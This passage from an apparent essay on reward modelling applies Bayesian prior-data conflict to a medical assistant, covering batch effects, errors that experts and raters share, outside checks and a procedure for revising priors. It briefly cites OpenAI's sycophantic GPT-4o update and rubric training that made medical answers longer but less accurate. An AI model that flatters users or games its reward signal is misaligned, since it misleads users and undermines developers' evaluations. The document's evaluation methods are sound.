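All of these methods discount the experts when their prior disagrees with the data. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data* that this framing is misleading, because data can conflict with a prior only through assumptions about how the data arose. If a prior is centered on 0 and the data give an estimate of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule gives an answer of 5 with no indication that the two disagree. The prior, the data model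 or both could be wrong.

Gelman's example is the sharp rise in Mississippi's fourth-grade reading scores after a change in education policy. Many similar gains in the past turned out to come from selection or manipulated data, which is a reason to doubt this one. People who doubt it on those grounds assume that the policy is typical of education reforms. People who believe the improvement is real assume that the scores are unbiased, even though schools may have changed which children took the test by holding some back a year. Investigating the dispute means examining both assumptions.

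For the medical assistant, the calculation of five standard errors assumes that the 50 comparisons are independent and come from the users the physicians had in mind. Suppose instead that all 50 come from one batch of raters, and that batches typically differ from the user population by 20 points. With the same physicians and the same recorded choices, adding this variation to the formula reduces the distance from 5 standard errors to 1.9, which is no longer a conflict at the 0.05 level.

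The developers should therefore examine the comparisons before discarding the physicians' guess. They can start by splitting the results by batch, rater and medical topic. Suppose users chose the detailed answer in 15 of 25 comparisons in one batch and 5 of 25 in another. If both batches measured the same thing, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The first batch alone is only 1.9 standard errors from the physicians' guess, so most of the conflict comes from the second. Its raters may have been in a hurry, or its detailed answers may have contained more errors.

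Nott and colleagues draw a related distinction between a wrong data model, in which no parameter value fits the data well, and a prior-data conflict, in which some value fits well but had very low probability under the prior. For a reward model, developers can look for cycles in which raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of single scores can explain. If the data model fits, they should then ask the physicians whether they were answering the same question. A physician who pictured worried parents may have given a good forecast for them and a poor one for medical students.

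When the data conflict with the prior, the best next step is usually to collect a fresh batch from different raters. If it agrees with the first, bad luck and a faulty batch become much less likely explanations for the conflict. But a second batch can repeat an error that all the raters share. Before OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o, trial users approved of the model and offline evaluations were generally good, but the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Automatically loosening a prior to fit those results would have moved the model in the wrong direction.

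### What agreement can hide

A low p-value signals a conflict between the prior and the data, which developers can investigate. Features missing from the model and answers that raters never see produce no such conflict, so the test cannot detect problems with them. Reserved comparisons can supply the missing answers if someone thinks to include them.

Errors that experts and raters share are even harder to detect. Suppose both favor detailed answers because detail looks authoritative, although only 60% of users would be better off with them. If 40 of 50 raters choose the detailed answer, the exact p-value against a Beta(80, 20) prior is 0.88, so the test finds no conflict. More comparisons from similar raters would strengthen both the estimate and the apparent agreement. Heavy-tailed and mixture priors can't help, because they loosen the prior's hold only when the data disagree with it.

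Developers need evidence from outside the reward model to find these errors. Judges who compare answers without seeing the rubric can notice qualities it omits, as they did when rubric training made medical answers longer and less accurate. Developers could also measure outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's impression of an answer. For example, they could follow up on whether users sought care, or test whether readers of an answer can say when to call an ambulance.

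Raters from other groups are useful when the original experts and raters have similar backgrounds. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how the company's models should behave. Most of their views agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they didn't. A survey like this can test a list of principles, but respondents can also overlook something that isn't on it.

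A follow-up by OpenAI partly addressed this problem. After ranking answers, participants rated six criteria from −10 to 10 and could add and rate their own. A patient could have added affordability even if no expert had mentioned it. However, other participants didn't see the added criteria, so the ratings of those criteria can't show how many people share a concern. Developers could show the most common additions to a second group before deciding which to include.

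### Who may revise the prior

If developers wait until they see the results to decide how to handle a conflict between the prior and the data, they can blame the data to keep a prior they like, or blame the experts to drop one they don't. The FDA's nonbinding draft guidance on clinical trials advises drug companies to specify the prior in the trial protocol, justify it, plan analyses with reasonable alternatives, and explain how they will handle a conflict. It also recommends simulating conflicts of different sizes when designing the trial. The same approach suits reward models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a looser process, in which the company revises individual parts of the spec as it learns from deployment and feedback.

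A team could adopt the following procedure before collecting its first comparison:

1. The developers record each prior, its source, its corrected weight, and any mixture weights. They also fix the dates of the checks and the p-values that will trigger a review, and name a reviewer who neither supplied the prior nor collected the data.
2. If the p-value is 0.05 or higher, the prior stays. The developers still report results with and without it, since the check may have missed a moderate error.
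3. If the p-value is between 0.0027 and 0.05, the prior stays for now, and the developers collect a new batch from different raters.
4. If the p-value is below 0.0027, the person responsible for the data examines the raters, the pairs and the differences between batches. The experts then explain what they had assumed, and the developers collect a new batch.
5. Only the reviewer may loosen or replace a forecast, and only if the conflict persists in the new batch and the examination has found no fault in the data that explains it. The reviewer first applies the discount or mixture chosen in step 1. A replacement prior must not be centered on the comparisons that triggered the review, because the model would then count them twice.
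6. Preference data alone can't overturn a standard, such as a rule that the assistant must say it is an AI. The people who adopted the standard decide whether to change it, and they publish their reasons.
7. Anyone may propose a missing feature or criterion, with no p-value required. The reviewer adds it if rubric-free judgments, measured outcomes or raters from another group show that it matters, and the developers then collect comparisons that vary it.
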